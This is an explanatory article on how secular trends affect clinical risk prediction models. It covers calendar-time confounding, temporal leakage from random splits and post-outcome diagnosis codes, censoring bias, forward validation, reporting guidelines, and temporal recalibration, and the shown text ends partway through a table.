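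A rougher calculation leads to the same conclusion. Each year, 10 to 20 people in every 1,000 started a statin, so at most about 10% started one within five years. Even if these people would have had a third of all events without treatment, and all took the drug from the first day, a statin that cut their event rate by 29%, the largest effect in the study, would have lowered the total by only about 10%. Pate and colleagues note that a count of this kind might have been enough to rule out statins without the more complex model.

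They estimated that starting a statin lowered the event rate by 20% to 29%, depending on sex and on whether the model included the date. These estimates agree reasonably well with randomised trials. Nobody can directly test the method's main assumption, that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctor's decision and the patient's risk, but this agreement is some reassurance about it.

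Missing records were a weakness, as more than half of the people in the training data had no recorded cholesterol ratio. When someone had no measurement at any point, the researchers estimated one value and used it at all ten time points, so the weights could not reflect a change that a doctor had seen and acted on. Some combinations of predictors produced extreme weights, which the researchers avoided by removing predictors from the weighting step. They also modelled only the start of treatment, although many people stop taking statins.

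Pate and colleagues also suggested that other drugs, particularly those for high blood pressure, may have contributed to the trend, but their study did not test this. If those drugs did contribute, the year term would be suitable for a decision about statins but could mislead a doctor who used the same score to decide on blood pressure treatment.

The other doubt is whether recording changed, since payments to general practices for recording certain conditions may have changed their habits. Hospital and death records are less affected by this, and studies that did not rely on general practice codes also found falling rates. The fall also seems too large for recording to explain all of it. About a quarter of the events in QRISK3's data appeared only in general practice records, so even if family doctors had stopped recording all of these, that would not account for a fall of a third. On this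 evidence, Pate and colleagues saw no strong argument against modelling the trend, but they wanted research into its causes because the case for modelling it would be much stronger if the fall were due to healthier living.

### When the date makes a harmless factor look protective

A trend can also distort the weights of other predictors, as in the example of body mass index. Suppose there are 1,000 children in each of two periods, and a health programme reaches 20% of them in the first period and 80% in the second. Deaths fall from 10% in the first period to 5% in the second, both among children the programme reached and among those it did not.

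| | Children in the programme | Deaths | Children outside it | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier period | 200 | 20 (10%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| Later period | 800 | 40 (5%) | 200 | 10 (5%) |
| Both periods together | 1,000 | 60 (6%) | 1,000 | 90 (9%) |

The programme makes no difference to deaths within each period, but in the pooled data it seems to prevent a third of them. This is confounding by calendar time, because most children in the programme belong to the later period, when the risk of death was lower for all children. Including the period in the analysis removes the false benefit.

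Risk factors, diseases and methods of diagnosis can all change over the same years, and also with the seasons. In *Machine learning models aimed at identifying risk factors for reducing morbidity*, Rieckmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) argue that many studies using machine learning to search for risk factors neither correct for these changes nor discuss them. They draw on simulations, data from Guinea-Bissau and examples from recent studies. They expect the problem to be greatest in low- and middle-income countries, where these changes can be rapid, and worry that health services will spend money on programmes that don't work.

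In the English statin-adjusted cardiovascular model for women, those taking atypical antipsychotic drugs had 1.46 times the event rate of similar women when the model left out the date, and 1.68 times when it included the date. For chronic kidney disease, the figure rose from 1.02 to 1.15. Antipsychotic use and recorded kidney disease had both become more common. The share of women with a kidney disease code rose from 0.33% among those who entered before 2010 to 0.95% among those who entered later. Without the date, the model probably attributed part of the general fall in risk to these two predictors. The weight for atrial fibrillation did not change.

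Adding the date to the model also changed the estimated effect of starting a statin on women's event rate, from a 29% reduction to a 23% reduction. We would expect this difference if more people were starting statins in later years, when heart disease was becoming rarer anyway. So an analyst who adjusts for treatment when estimating a trend may also need to adjust for the trend when estimating the effect of treatment.

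Accounting for calendar time sometimes makes little difference to the estimates. *Multiple time scales in modeling the incidence of infections* compares two analyses of risk factors for catching MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, in intensive care. One counted time from admission, and the other used calendar time, which allows for outbreaks and changes in hygiene. Most estimates from one analysis lay within the margin of error of the other.

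Adjusting for the date can also remove a real effect. If the programme in the invented example were a vaccine that stopped an infection from spreading, it would protect unvaccinated children as well, and deaths would fall equally in both groups. The table would look the same. An analyst who adjusted for the date would conclude that the vaccine did nothing, although it had caused the entire fall. Choosing between the two explanations requires other evidence, such as a comparison with towns that introduced the vaccine later.

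### A risk factor that disappeared

Rieckmann (2024), in *Discovering Subgroups of Children With High Mortality in Urban Guinea-Bissau*, used data on 21,005 children in the capital, Bissau, to look for groups at high risk of dying between six weeks and three years of age. The search used children born from 2003 to 2011, of whom 5.2% died, and its findings were tested on children born from 2012 to 2016, of whom 2.9% died. Because mortality had fallen roughly in a straight line, the maps of high-risk areas were adjusted for birth year with a linear term.

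Several findings from the earlier births were weaker or absent among the later births. The maps showed four areas with high mortality among the earlier births, but only one still seemed to have a higher rate later, and chance could explain that difference. Twins born in the rainy season had 7.0 more deaths per 100 than other children in the earlier data and 1.3 more in the later data. Either the first result was partly chance or care for twins improved.

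The largest risk factor in the earlier data, having a mother who was not on the survey's register, was too rare to analyse in the later data. Of the children in this group, 19.1% died, compared with 4.7% of the others, but the group shrank from 3.6% of the earlier births to 0.1% of the later ones. Rieckmann suggests that a change in data collection may explain this. Until 2013 a separate team registered the mothers, but from then on the person who registered a child in a new family also registered the mother. The estimate for this group was adjusted for calendar time and still gave 16.7 extra deaths per 100, so the dependence on registration procedure became apparent only with the later births.

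### Why the same confounding may be harmless in a prediction

If a model is used only for prediction, we don't need to know why a predictor works. In the invented example, a model that used only programme membership would predict a risk of 6% for children in the programme and 9% for the others. Its average prediction would be 8.4% in the earlier period, when the true rate was 10%, and 6.6% in the later one, when it was 5%. A model with no predictors would predict 7.5% for every child. Although the programme's apparent benefit is false, including membership reduces the error in the average prediction from 2.5 percentage points to 1.6 in each period, because membership partly indicates the date.

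This works only while membership and mortality keep moving together. Suppose the programme loses its funding and reaches only 20% of children in a third period, while mortality stays at 5%. The model's average prediction returns to 8.4%, which is further from the actual 5% than the 7.5% predicted by the model with no predictors. A model that included the period, with the latest value carried forward, would predict 5%.

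The predictors in a model are a poor guide to causes, even when the date isn't one of them. Markus, Rijnbeek and Reps (2022), in *Why predicting risk can't identify 'risk factors'*, built more than 450 models with a method that keeps only the most useful predictors. The chosen predictors varied considerably between databases and between definitions of the outcome. A developer can accept this variation if the predictions stay accurate, but a health ministry can't rely on the chosen predictors to decide what to fund.

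Using the date to predict risk and using it to study causes require different tests. For prediction, developers can check whether including the date makes predictions for later patients more accurate. Accurate predictions aren't enough to answer a question about causes, because models with quite different weights can predict equally well. Deciding whether to treat a patient requires both kinds of test, because the doctor needs an accurate estimate of the patient's risk without treatment, and many patients in the data were treated.

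### Models that change the outcome they predict

Using a model can create a time trend by changing who gets treated. In the earlier example, 100 people have an untreated risk of 12% and the treatment threshold is 10%. A correct model leads doctors to give them all a statin, and 9 have events instead of 12. Developers then refit the model on these records, and it predicts 9%. That is below the threshold, so doctors don't treat the next 100 people. Twelve of them have events, and the next refit raises the prediction to 12% again. A year term could make the model underestimate untreated risk even more, because it would extend the fall from 12% to 9% and predict about 7% for the following group.

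Real cycles would be weaker, because many eligible people never take a statin. Each cycle would also take at least a decade, because the model predicts a ten-year outcome. If a hospital model predicts an event within days and staff act on the prediction at once, a cycle could finish within a year or two.

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh described this problem in 2019 in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* and proposed that developers model the interventions together with the outcome. In *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims*, Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues agreed about the problem but replied that including interventions directly is not enough. As with the New Zealand woman's blood pressure drugs, an ordinary regression also picks up doctors' reasons for intervening. Sperrin and colleagues want developers to use methods such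 as reweighting to estimate the "treatment-naïve" risk, meaning the risk without intervention. They expect these predictions to become outdated more slowly, because treating more people does not in itself change the untreated risk.

They also acknowledge that this is much harder than ordinary prediction, and the English data suggest that it is sometimes hardly worth the effort. In the model that included the date, women's average five-year risk was 0.83% under current care and 0.86% without statins. The gap would be wider for people near the treatment threshold, for ten-year risks, and for treatments that doctors start more often. Randomised trials avoid the bias that arises when doctors choose whom to treat, but Van Geloven and colleagues note that many trials are small and exclude the kinds of patient doctors see every day.

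Eskenazi's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes research at the Icahn School of Medicine and the University of Michigan, which found that when hospitals act on a model's predictions, they can change the conditions under which that model and others were trained, often for the worse. For example, if an alert for kidney injury prompts earlier treatment, a separate model of death in hospital may begin to overestimate risk, even though nobody has changed it.

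A model can harm patients while its accuracy improves. This is more worrying than falling accuracy, which would at least warn the developers. Suppose 200 people with cancer all received a demanding treatment, and 30 of 100 survived in group A and 60 of 100 in group B. A model trained on these records correctly ranks group A as the higher risk, with an AUROC of 0.65. Doctors conclude that the treatment is futile for group A and stop giving it to similar patients, but without it only 10 of 100 survive. The AUROC rises to 0.77, while 20 more people die. Refitting the model on the new records would reinforce the mistake, because they show 90% mortality in group A.

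Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) name this danger in the title of their paper, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. *From algorithms to action* (2024), a commentary on cancer models, argues that neither the guidelines on validating prediction models nor the American Joint Committee on Cancer's checklist for endorsing them protects against models that are accurate in tests but harmful in use.

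Good calibration after a model comes into use can also be misleading. Suppose 12% of people with a predicted risk of 12% had events before doctors began to use the model. If 12% of similar people still have events afterwards, acting on the prediction has not changed the average outcome at that level of risk. If only 9% do, the model now overestimates risk, possibly because the treatment it prompted is working.

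## How does information from the future leak into a model's test results?

Temporal leakage occurs when developers train or test a model with information that would not have existed when the prediction was needed. The information can come from other patients, if the training data include people seen after the test patients, or from later entries in the patient's own record. The model then predicts less accurately in a hospital than in its published tests, because the future information is not yet available there.

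### Random splits

Researchers usually test clinical models on patients drawn at random from the whole study period, according to *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023). A model that predicts the outcome of a patient seen in 2007 may then have learned from patients seen in 2010. In the Boston intensive-care data, random splitting hid much of the effect of the software change. A random forest scored an AUROC of 0.82 on a random split but averaged 0.76 across later years.

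A random split especially exaggerates the accuracy of models that use the year as a predictor. Suppose a hospital's death rate was 10% every year from 2010 to 2014 and fell to 6% in 2015, when a new emergency unit opened. With a random split, most of the 2015 patients are in the training data, so a model with a separate category for each year correctly predicts 6% for the 2015 patients in the test data. The same kind of model built at the end of 2014, with that year's value carried forward, would have predicted 10% for 2015 and overestimated deaths by 67%.

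### Hidden dates

Public databases often disguise dates to protect patients' privacy, which can make it impossible to test a model on later patients. In MIMIC-III, each patient's dates are shifted by a different random amount. Researchers who sort its patients by date and test on the "latest" ones are in effect testing on a random sample, and a year term built from the same dates contains only noise. Intervals within one patient's record remain accurate because all of that patient's dates shift by the same amount.

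MIMIC-IV places patients in three-year ranges, so researchers can test a model on later patients but cannot move the test period forward one year at a time. The range alone also doesn't show whether a patient from 2014–2016 was treated before or after the switch to ICD-10 in October 2015.

A model can infer a rough date from other fields even if its developers removed every date from the data. The version of the diagnosis codes separates patients seen before the coding switch from those seen after it, and the item numbers in MIMIC-III do the same for the software change.

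### Choosing when to observe each patient

A case-control study compares people who had an event (cases) with people who did not (controls). Researchers must choose a date at which to observe each person, and for cases they often count back from the event. A doctor can't do this, because nobody knows in advance that a patient is three months away from a heart attack.

Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal bias in case-control design*, demonstrated the problem with childbirth, where the timing is easy to follow. They used 2015 insurance claims for 30,000 women who gave birth between February and December and 30,000 women of similar age and area who did not. The models received one month of each woman's claims, from three months before the birth or a matched date. At that point, the women who gave birth were about six months pregnant. The models predicted well on test data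 from women observed in the same way.

The researchers then used the same models to predict, from every woman's January claims, which women would give birth that year. Performance fell sharply, mostly because the models missed births. A woman who gives birth in November is not yet pregnant in January, and the models confidently predicted that such women would not give birth. A neural network beat logistic regression on the first test but did worse on the second, so a more powerful method did not solve the problem. Models trained on January claims from the start performed between these two results, and their performance is a fair measure of how well January claims can predict births that year.

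The same fault can exaggerate a risk factor. One study measured lipoprotein(a), a blood protein, in people who had just had a heart attack. Yuan and colleagues simulated what the study would have found if it had measured the protein at random times before the attacks. If levels had risen gradually before the attacks, the association with heart attacks would have been 17% to 64% as strong as reported. The range is wide because nobody had recorded how the levels changed over that period.

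This bias concerns the time to the event, but it can also make the calendar year misleadingly predictive when cases and controls come from different years. Suppose researchers observe 1,000 cases at diagnosis, spread evenly over 2006 to 2015, and 1,000 controls at their last visit, always in 2015. A model that uses only the year can assign a higher risk to everyone seen before 2015. It then ranks 900 of the cases above every control and ties the other 100 with the controls, for an AUROC of 0.95, even if the disease is equally common every year.

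Yuan and colleagues suggest observing people at randomly chosen times before the event, using several periods from each person's record, or starting everyone on a date that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as 1 January. A fixed start date is the easiest of these to copy in practice. A model that uses the year as a predictor needs one such date in each year.

### Codes that staff enter after discharge

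*Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* explains that hospitals assign diagnosis codes mainly for billing, usually after the patient has left, and that the codes don't show when a doctor made the diagnosis. A model that predicts death in hospital from the same admission's codes is therefore usually using information recorded after the outcome was known.

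Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, measured how much leaked diagnosis codes help a model predict death. They trained three types of model on 422,534 admissions in MIMIC-IV, 2.0% of which ended in death, with diagnosis codes as the only predictors. The AUROCs were between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that also used many other parts of the record. The codes most strongly linked to death included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. One model also relied heavily on a less obvious code, superficial injury to the cornea. Ramadan and colleagues think staff may record such minor problems mainly when a patient is stable, so the code would mark a low risk of death.

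Studies often predict the outcome of an admission using that admission's own diagnosis codes. Among 100 frequently cited prediction studies that used MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV, 92 predicted an outcome of the same admission, and 37 of those used that admission's codes, although the documentation of both databases warns against it. Fernández-Narro and colleagues did the same in their yearly models of death in hospital, which fell into two clusters, before and after the switch to ICD-10. Their comparison can still reveal a change in the codes, but no doctor could have used those models at the bedside.

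Many American codes carry a flag for conditions present on admission, but coders add the flag after they assign the code, so it also comes too late. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time when the record system stored each item, and taking diagnoses only from earlier admissions or a dated problem list. Even codes from earlier admissions need checking, since hospitals may revise them during disputes with insurers.

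### Treatments that come after the prediction

Çınar and Adalı measured the effect of using information from after diagnosis in models that predict whether American lung cancer patients will die within 12 months of diagnosis. They trained the models on 87,281 patients diagnosed in 2018–2021 and tested them on 22,012 diagnosed in 2022. One set of models used only what doctors knew at diagnosis. Another added five later variables: chemotherapy, radiotherapy, type of surgery, the reason for not having surgery, and the time from diagnosis to treatment.

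Removing the five variables cut the AUROC of the best model, a gradient-boosted tree, from 0.880 to 0.840. Cancer stage alone had an AUROC of 0.779, so the model without the five variables improved on stage by 0.061. The leaked variables would have made that gain look about two-thirds larger.

Two of the variables nearly revealed the outcome. One recorded why a patient did not have surgery, and its categories included death before the operation. All 116 training patients in that category died within the year. The other, time to treatment, revealed the outcome less directly. Among patients with no recorded time, 73.0% died within the year, compared with 26.8% of the others, because many of them never received treatment.

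Testing on later patients did not expose this leak, because the 2022 records contained the same five variables. Splitting the data by date keeps a model from learning from later patients, but to find leakage from a patient's own future, researchers have to check when each predictor becomes known.

### Why recent patients can look safe

Using the year as a predictor causes a separate problem when the newest patients have had less time to have the outcome. Suppose 1,000 people a year receive a diagnosis, spread evenly over the year, and 35% die within 12 months at a steady pace. If the records end on 31 December 2023, patients diagnosed that year have had six months of follow-up on average, and only about 175 of their 350 deaths have happened. Their apparent risk depends on how the researchers handle patients with incomplete follow-up.

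| Treatment of patients diagnosed in 2023 | Patients kept | Deaths | Apparent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everyone without a recorded death as a survivor | 1,000 | 175 | 17.5% |
| Drop patients with less than 12 months of follow-up, unless they died | 175 | 175 | 100% |
| Drop everyone diagnosed in 2023 | 0 | – | None; the model uses earlier years |

With the first choice, a model with a year term would estimate that the risk halved in 2023, and a straight-line trend would carry some of that false improvement into later years. With the second, the model would estimate that the disease had become far more deadly. Çınar and Adalı avoided both errors by leaving out every patient diagnosed in 2023.

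The second error is obvious when it affects a whole year of patients but harder to see when it affects only a few. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable machine-learning risk stratification at the time of diagnosis for 3-year mortality*, studied 41,057 American men whose prostate cancer had already spread at diagnosis. They excluded men who were still alive when their follow-up ended before 36 months, but kept those who had died. Among patients diagnosed in 2017–2020, this removed 351 of 19,473 men from the analysis of deaths from any cause, and 52.5% of the rest died within three years. If all 351 had survived three years, the true figure would have been 51.6%. Wang and colleagues mention shorter follow-up as one possible reason why their model gives later patients a lower risk, but excluding these men has the opposite effect because it makes recent years look slightly more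 dangerous.

Outcomes can also be missing because nobody recorded them. *Short-term mortality after intensive care admission*, a study of leukaemia patients in MIMIC-IV, followed 311 people who left hospital alive, of whom 111 had no recorded date of death. One-year mortality was 45.0% if all 111 survived the year and 80.7% if they all died within it. If such gaps are more common among recent patients, a year term will make the missing deaths look like a fall in mortality.

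### When follow-up ends on the same day for everyone

Cox models and survival curves can use patients with incomplete follow-up by counting each patient until their data end and then removing, or censoring, them. This works only if censored patients have the same future risk as those who remain.

Hansen, Overgaard and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating a population cumulative incidence under calendar time trends*, explain why a secular trend breaks this assumption. When a study ends on a fixed date,

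length of follow-up = end date − entry date

Follow-up ends on the same date for everyone, so people who entered earlier can be followed for longer. If risk depends on the entry date, it is also related to the length of possible follow-up, and the people who remain in the calculation longest are not typical of the whole group.

One example uses two groups of equal size. The first has an event rate of 0.25 a year and two years of follow-up, and the second has a rate of 0.50 a year and only one year of follow-up. The true share of people who have an event within two years is 51.3%. A survival curve that pools the groups gives about 46.1%, because its second year contains only the lower-risk group.

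The error can also go the other way. Hansen and colleagues followed children born in Denmark between 1980 and 2007 until the end of 2013 for a diagnosis of hyperkinetic disorder, a condition similar to ADHD. Pooling all the birth years gave a risk of 326 per 10,000, although no single birth year had reached more than 229. The pooled curve combined the frequent childhood diagnoses of people born later with the adult diagnoses of people born earlier. The pooled estimate would be right only if those born later went on to receive adult diagnoses at the same rate, which is doubtful if doctors are just making the diagnosis earlier in life. Averaging the results for each birth year gave 182 per 10,000, but that is the risk of a diagnosis before 2014, not the lifetime risk, since the youngest children were only six.

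A ten-year risk model has the same problem, because the later years of its baseline S₀(t) come only from people who entered early. Including the date of entry can fix this. People who entered on the same day have the same possible length of follow-up, so once the model accounts for the date, that length is no longer related to risk. The fix assumes that the trend multiplies the event rate by the same factor throughout follow-up, which can't be checked for years that the later entrants have not yet reached. Hansen and colleagues recommend estimating risk separately for narrow groups of entry dates, which shows whether there is a trend and how the groups differ.

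### Testing a model as if the later years had not happened

A sound test copies what a developer could have done at a particular date in the past:

1. Fix the moment of prediction, and keep only the values that the record system had stored by then.
2. Choose a cut-off date. Train only on patients whose outcomes were complete and on record by that date, which leaves a gap between the last training patient and the first test patient.
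3. Make every other choice with the training data alone, including how to fill in missing values, which settings to use and where to put the treatment threshold.
4. Test the model on patients seen after the cut-off.
5. Move the cut-off forward by a year and repeat.
6. Report the AUROC and the calibration for each test year separately.
7. Put the model through the whole sequence with the year term, without it, and without it but recalibrated at each cut-off.

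The table shows the dates for a 12-month outcome that takes up to three months to reach the records, using data from January 2010 to March 2021.

| Cut-off date | Patients in training | Patients in testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2017 | January 2010 to September 2015 | 2017, 2018 and 2019 |
| 1 January 2018 | January 2010 to September 2016 | 2018 and 2019 |
| 1 January 2019 | January 2010 to September 2017 | 2019 |

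Zhou and colleagues built a software package for tests of this kind, which they compare to backtesting an investment strategy on past prices. The package trains a model at each point in time and tests it on data from all later points, which shows how quickly each version loses accuracy. It can also show whether old records still help. In their six medical datasets, training on all past records was often best, but in some, using only recent records worked better.

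Neither cancer study left the gap between training and test patients described in step 2. Çınar and Adalı trained on patients diagnosed up to the end of 2021 and tested on those diagnosed from January 2022. At the start of that month, nobody knew whether the patients diagnosed in 2021 who were still alive would survive for 12 months after diagnosis. The gap matters more for longer outcomes. At the start of 2020, a developer predicting three-year mortality would have had complete outcomes only for men diagnosed by the end of 2016, but Wang and colleagues' model for 2020 was also trained on men diagnosed from 2017 to 2019.

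A survival model can shorten the gap by using recent patients up to the cut-off, as Pate and colleagues did when they ignored everything that happened after 1 January 2010. This relies on the assumption that censoring is unrelated to risk, which a trend over calendar time can violate.

Step 7 includes the recalibrated model because, as in Pate and colleagues' test, beating an unchanged model doesn't show that a year term is better than simple recalibration.

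### Leaving out one year at a time

Some researchers use a test that lies between a random split and a strictly forward one. They leave out one calendar year, train on all the others, test on the missing year, and repeat this for every year. A model tested on 2015, for example, has trained on data from both 2014 and 2016, so a year term only has to fill in a value between two known ones.

Wang and colleagues ran this test on the men diagnosed between 2010 and 2020, with the year of diagnosis among the predictors, and compared it with testing a model trained only on earlier years. For death from prostate cancer within three years, the AUROC was 0.701 when they left out one year at a time and 0.696 when they trained only on earlier years. For death from any cause, it was 0.703 and 0.699.

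The gap was so small for several reasons. Year of diagnosis hardly helps to rank men, and removing it from the main model left the AUROC at 0.701. The ranking depended largely on age, tumour grade, the level of PSA (a blood marker for prostate cancer) and spread to the liver, whose links to survival probably changed little in a decade. Three-year mortality from the cancer also fell fairly steadily, from 56% to 45%, or about one percentage point a year, and each forward test covered only the next year. Even the gap of 0.005 may not reflect the loss of future information, because the forward test's predictions for its first years were based on very few patients and were its worst. By 2019–2020 its AUROC was between 0.711 and 0.716.

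When Wang and colleagues trained the model once, on 2010–2016, and tested it on 2017–2020, it predicted about 10% more cancer deaths than occurred. The model used CatBoost, a tree method, so it held the trend flat after 2016 while the actual death rate kept falling. Removing the year slightly worsened the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, from 0.220 to 0.224. Of the men the model without the year placed in the highest-risk group, 64% died, compared with 67% when the year was included, which suggests that it was overestimating risk for later patients. Including the year made the predicted level of risk slightly more accurate but did not improve the ranking of patients.

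Wang and colleagues advise against using the model for men diagnosed after 2020 without recalibrating it to local data. They tested it on 150 men at a Chinese hospital, where cancer deaths were 1.23 times as common as predicted and the AUROC fell to 0.59. The sample is small and the hospitals differ in many ways, but there is no particular reason to expect a year term estimated from American records to fit the trend in another country.

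### What the reporting guidelines ask about dates

TRIPOD+AI is a checklist of what researchers should report when they develop or test a prediction model. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, ask authors to give:

- the dates when patients began and stopped entering the data, and when follow-up ended;
- the period over which the model predicts the outcome, and when the researchers assessed it;
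- when they measured each predictor;
- how they divided the data between training and testing;
- how long they followed the patients.

The checklist covers reporting and does not prescribe methods, so a study with a random split can satisfy every item. It doesn't require calibration by calendar year or a gap before the test period. Authors must describe the mathematical form of their predictors, which would include a year term, but they don't have to state what value that term takes after the data end.

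*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for judging the quality of studies that develop or test prediction models, defines data leakage as the accidental use of development data in the test, which usually makes the model look better than it is. This definition doesn't cover the lung cancer example, where a category for patients who died before surgery revealed the outcome even though the training and test patients were different people.

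The tool deals with such predictors in a separate part. According to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a review that applied the tool, assessors consider whether the predictors would be available when doctors use the model and examine the timing of the outcome. Ramadan and colleagues want authors to make this check easier by briefly stating where each type of predictor comes from and when it becomes known.

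## Which methods keep a model current without a year term?

Developers can re-estimate part or all of a model from recent patients instead of projecting a trend forward. This assumes that the next patients will resemble the recent ones. The methods differ mainly in how many parameters they re-estimate, and re-estimating more parameters requires more recent outcomes.

### Changing the intercept, the slope or every weight

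The lightest update changes only the intercept. Developers calculate the old model's log-odds for each recent patient, hold them fixed and estimate a single correction, a:

new log-odds = a + old log-odds

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the model predicted 100 events, but 60 happened. Setting a to −0.59 lowers the predicted total to 60. It also changes the three risks from 4%, 10% and 25% to 2.3%, 5.8% and 15.6%, close to the observed 2.4%, 6% and 15%. With 60 events, the 95% margin on a is about ±0.27, so the corrected odds could still be wrong by a factor of 1.3 in either direction.

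For a Cox model, the equivalent is to re-estimate the baseline on new data and keep every weight, as *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* explains. If recent patients have events at 0.8 times the expected rate, a ten-year risk of 12% becomes 1 − 0.88^0.8, or 9.7%.

The next update also changes the slope:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

With a = −0.4 and b = 0.8, the original risks of 4%, 10% and 25% become 5.0%, 10.4% and 21.8%. The predicted total stays at about 100 events, but the predictions are less extreme. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* applied both updates to models of child deaths in hospitals with limited resources. If b is positive, neither update changes how patients rank by risk, so neither can correct the weight of a single predictor.

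Refitting can keep a model current because it estimates every weight again. Developers can also use a statistical test to choose between the three methods. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) tried five strategies on lung-transplant patients. One of them, the closed testing procedure, uses a more extensive update only if it fits the recent data significantly better than a less extensive one.

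### When a full refit did worse

Ma and colleagues measured how many new outcomes each update needs. Their score uses the answers of American pupils in grades 9 to 12 to 14 survey questions, on subjects such as bullying, sleep and alcohol, to estimate whether a pupil has attempted suicide in the past year. It therefore classifies self-reported past events rather than predicting future ones. They trained it on the 2015 survey and applied it to the 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2023 surveys. The AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but the score predicted too many attempts in three of the four later surveys. In 2017, reported attempts were 83% of the number predicted.

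They then drew between 250 and 4,000 pupils from each later survey, updated the score with those pupils' answers, and tested it on other pupils from the same survey. They did this 50 times for each sample size. The table gives the results for samples of 1,000 pupils, of whom about 80 to 110 reported an attempt. The ranges cover the four surveys.

| Update | Repeats with close calibration | Median AUROC |
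|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 76–88% | 0.850–0.859 |
| Intercept and slope | 66–84% | 0.848–0.857 |
| Full refit | 22–70% | 0.842–0.847 |

Close calibration here means an intercept within 0.10 of zero and a slope between 0.90 and 1.10. The researchers set this rule beforehand but did not test how it affects decisions. With 250 pupils, and only about 19 to 27 attempts per sample, refitting did much worse than updating the intercept. It lowered the AUROC by about 0.04 and gave worse results in all 50 repeats for every survey, and shrinking the refitted weights more strongly did not eliminate the difference. With 2,000 pupils, the intercept update achieved close calibration in at least 92% of repeats.

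The refit was at a disadvantage because it used only the new sample, and a refit on the 2015 and new answers together would have been a stronger competitor. Two of the study's results are also reasons not to update automatically. In 2021 the old score was already well calibrated, and updating it with small samples mainly added random error. Replacing the 2015 score with one trained on the immediately preceding survey did not reliably help either, since only one of three such models was closely calibrated.

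A model refitted on very few patients can predict badly. Elayan, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)*, modelled death within five years of a diagnosis of COPD, a progressive lung disease. A model they trained on 235 recent patients from North East England had a calibration slope of about 0.29, so its predictions were far too extreme. An older model from the rest of England had a slope of 1.01 on the same patients and needed no update.

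### Temporal recalibration: old weights, recent baseline

Even an intercept update needs complete outcomes, which for a ten-year risk come only from patients who entered the records at least ten years ago. Booth, Riley and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal recalibration for improving prognostic model development and risk predictions*, reduce this delay in two steps:

1. Fit a survival model to all patients, which gives the weights β₁ to βₖ.
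2. Choose a recent window, such as 2004–2005. Keep the weights fixed and estimate the baseline event rate again, counting only the follow-up time and events that fall within the window.

The resulting model is

event rate at time t = h₀,new(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ)

where h₀,new(t) is the baseline from the window. Someone diagnosed on 1 January 2004 contributes the first two years after diagnosis. Someone diagnosed on 1 January 1998 who was still alive in 2004 contributes the seventh and eighth years. Together, patients from different years supply a recent event rate for every stage of follow-up, although nobody diagnosed in the window has ten years of data.

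Suppose, for example, that all patients are diagnosed on 1 January, with the same number each year, and that their risk of dying within a year falls steadily from 20% for those diagnosed in 1996 to 11% for those diagnosed in 2005. An ordinary analysis gives a first-year risk of 15.5%, while the 2004–2005 window gives 11.5%.

Cancer researchers already used such windows in a method called period analysis, which estimates the weights from the window as well as the baseline. Booth and colleagues compared the approaches on 48,861 Americans diagnosed with colon cancer from 1996 to 2005, then tested them on 5,601 patients diagnosed in 2006 and followed until 2015. These are the results for the Cox models:

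| Method | Data for the weights | Data for the baseline | Excess in predicted ten-year risk of death from the cancer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 1996–2005 | 1996–2005 | 15.5% | 0.788 |
| Period analysis | 2004–2005 | 2004–2005 | 10.1% | 0.788 |
| Temporal recalibration | 1996–2005 | 2004–2005 | 9.5% | 0.788 |

Temporal recalibration removed about two-fifths of the error. Much of the rest probably arose because survival kept improving after 2005, which neither temporal recalibration nor period analysis tries to anticipate. The two methods gave almost the same average predictions, but period analysis estimated the weights from only 2,900 deaths, compared with 12,040 for temporal recalibration, so its standard errors were about twice as large.

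That difference matters more in small datasets. In *Using temporal recalibration to improve the calibration of risk prediction models*, the same group used only 4,683 patients and a three-year window. Period analysis was slightly better calibrated on average, but it underestimated the risk of death from the cancer among patients aged 85 and over. Many of these patients had died before the window opened, leaving 315 of the original 532. Temporal recalibration was better calibrated for this age group because it estimated the effect of age from all 532.

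The method assumes that the weights have not changed. Researchers in the 2020 study checked this with a simpler model built on patients diagnosed from 1986 to 1995. Its predicted ten-year survival for the 2006 patients was 12 percentage points too low. After they re-estimated its baseline from 2004–2005 data, the gap was below 2 points, and its average predictions matched those of a recalibrated model with weights from 1996–2005.

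Booth and colleagues also considered adding the year of diagnosis as a predictor and setting it to the latest year for predictions, but did not test this. They argue that developers would have to model the shape of the trend correctly, and that long-term predictions for patients diagnosed in the latest year would depend more on extrapolation. With a window, the long-term event rates come directly from patients diagnosed earlier.

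The same idea works in a logistic model. Elayan, Broomfield and colleagues trained their COPD model on 55,593 patients diagnosed between 2004 and September 2012. For patients diagnosed over roughly the next two years, the model predicted that 76% would survive five years, but 79% did. When the researchers re-estimated the intercept using only the training patients diagnosed since 2010, the gap fell from 3 percentage points to less than 1. However, this version needs complete five-year outcomes, so developers could not have used it until late 2017.

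### How recent should the records be?

A short window follows changes closely but contains few events. *Using temporal recalibration to improve the calibration of risk prediction models* shows how quickly the number of events falls as the window shortens. The shrinkage factor in the table estimates how much period analysis overfits. A value of 0.93 means that predictions for new patients should be about 7% less spread out on the log-odds or log-hazard scale.

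| Window | Deaths from colon cancer | Shrinkage factor |
|---|---|---|
| All ten years | 1,176 | 0.99 |
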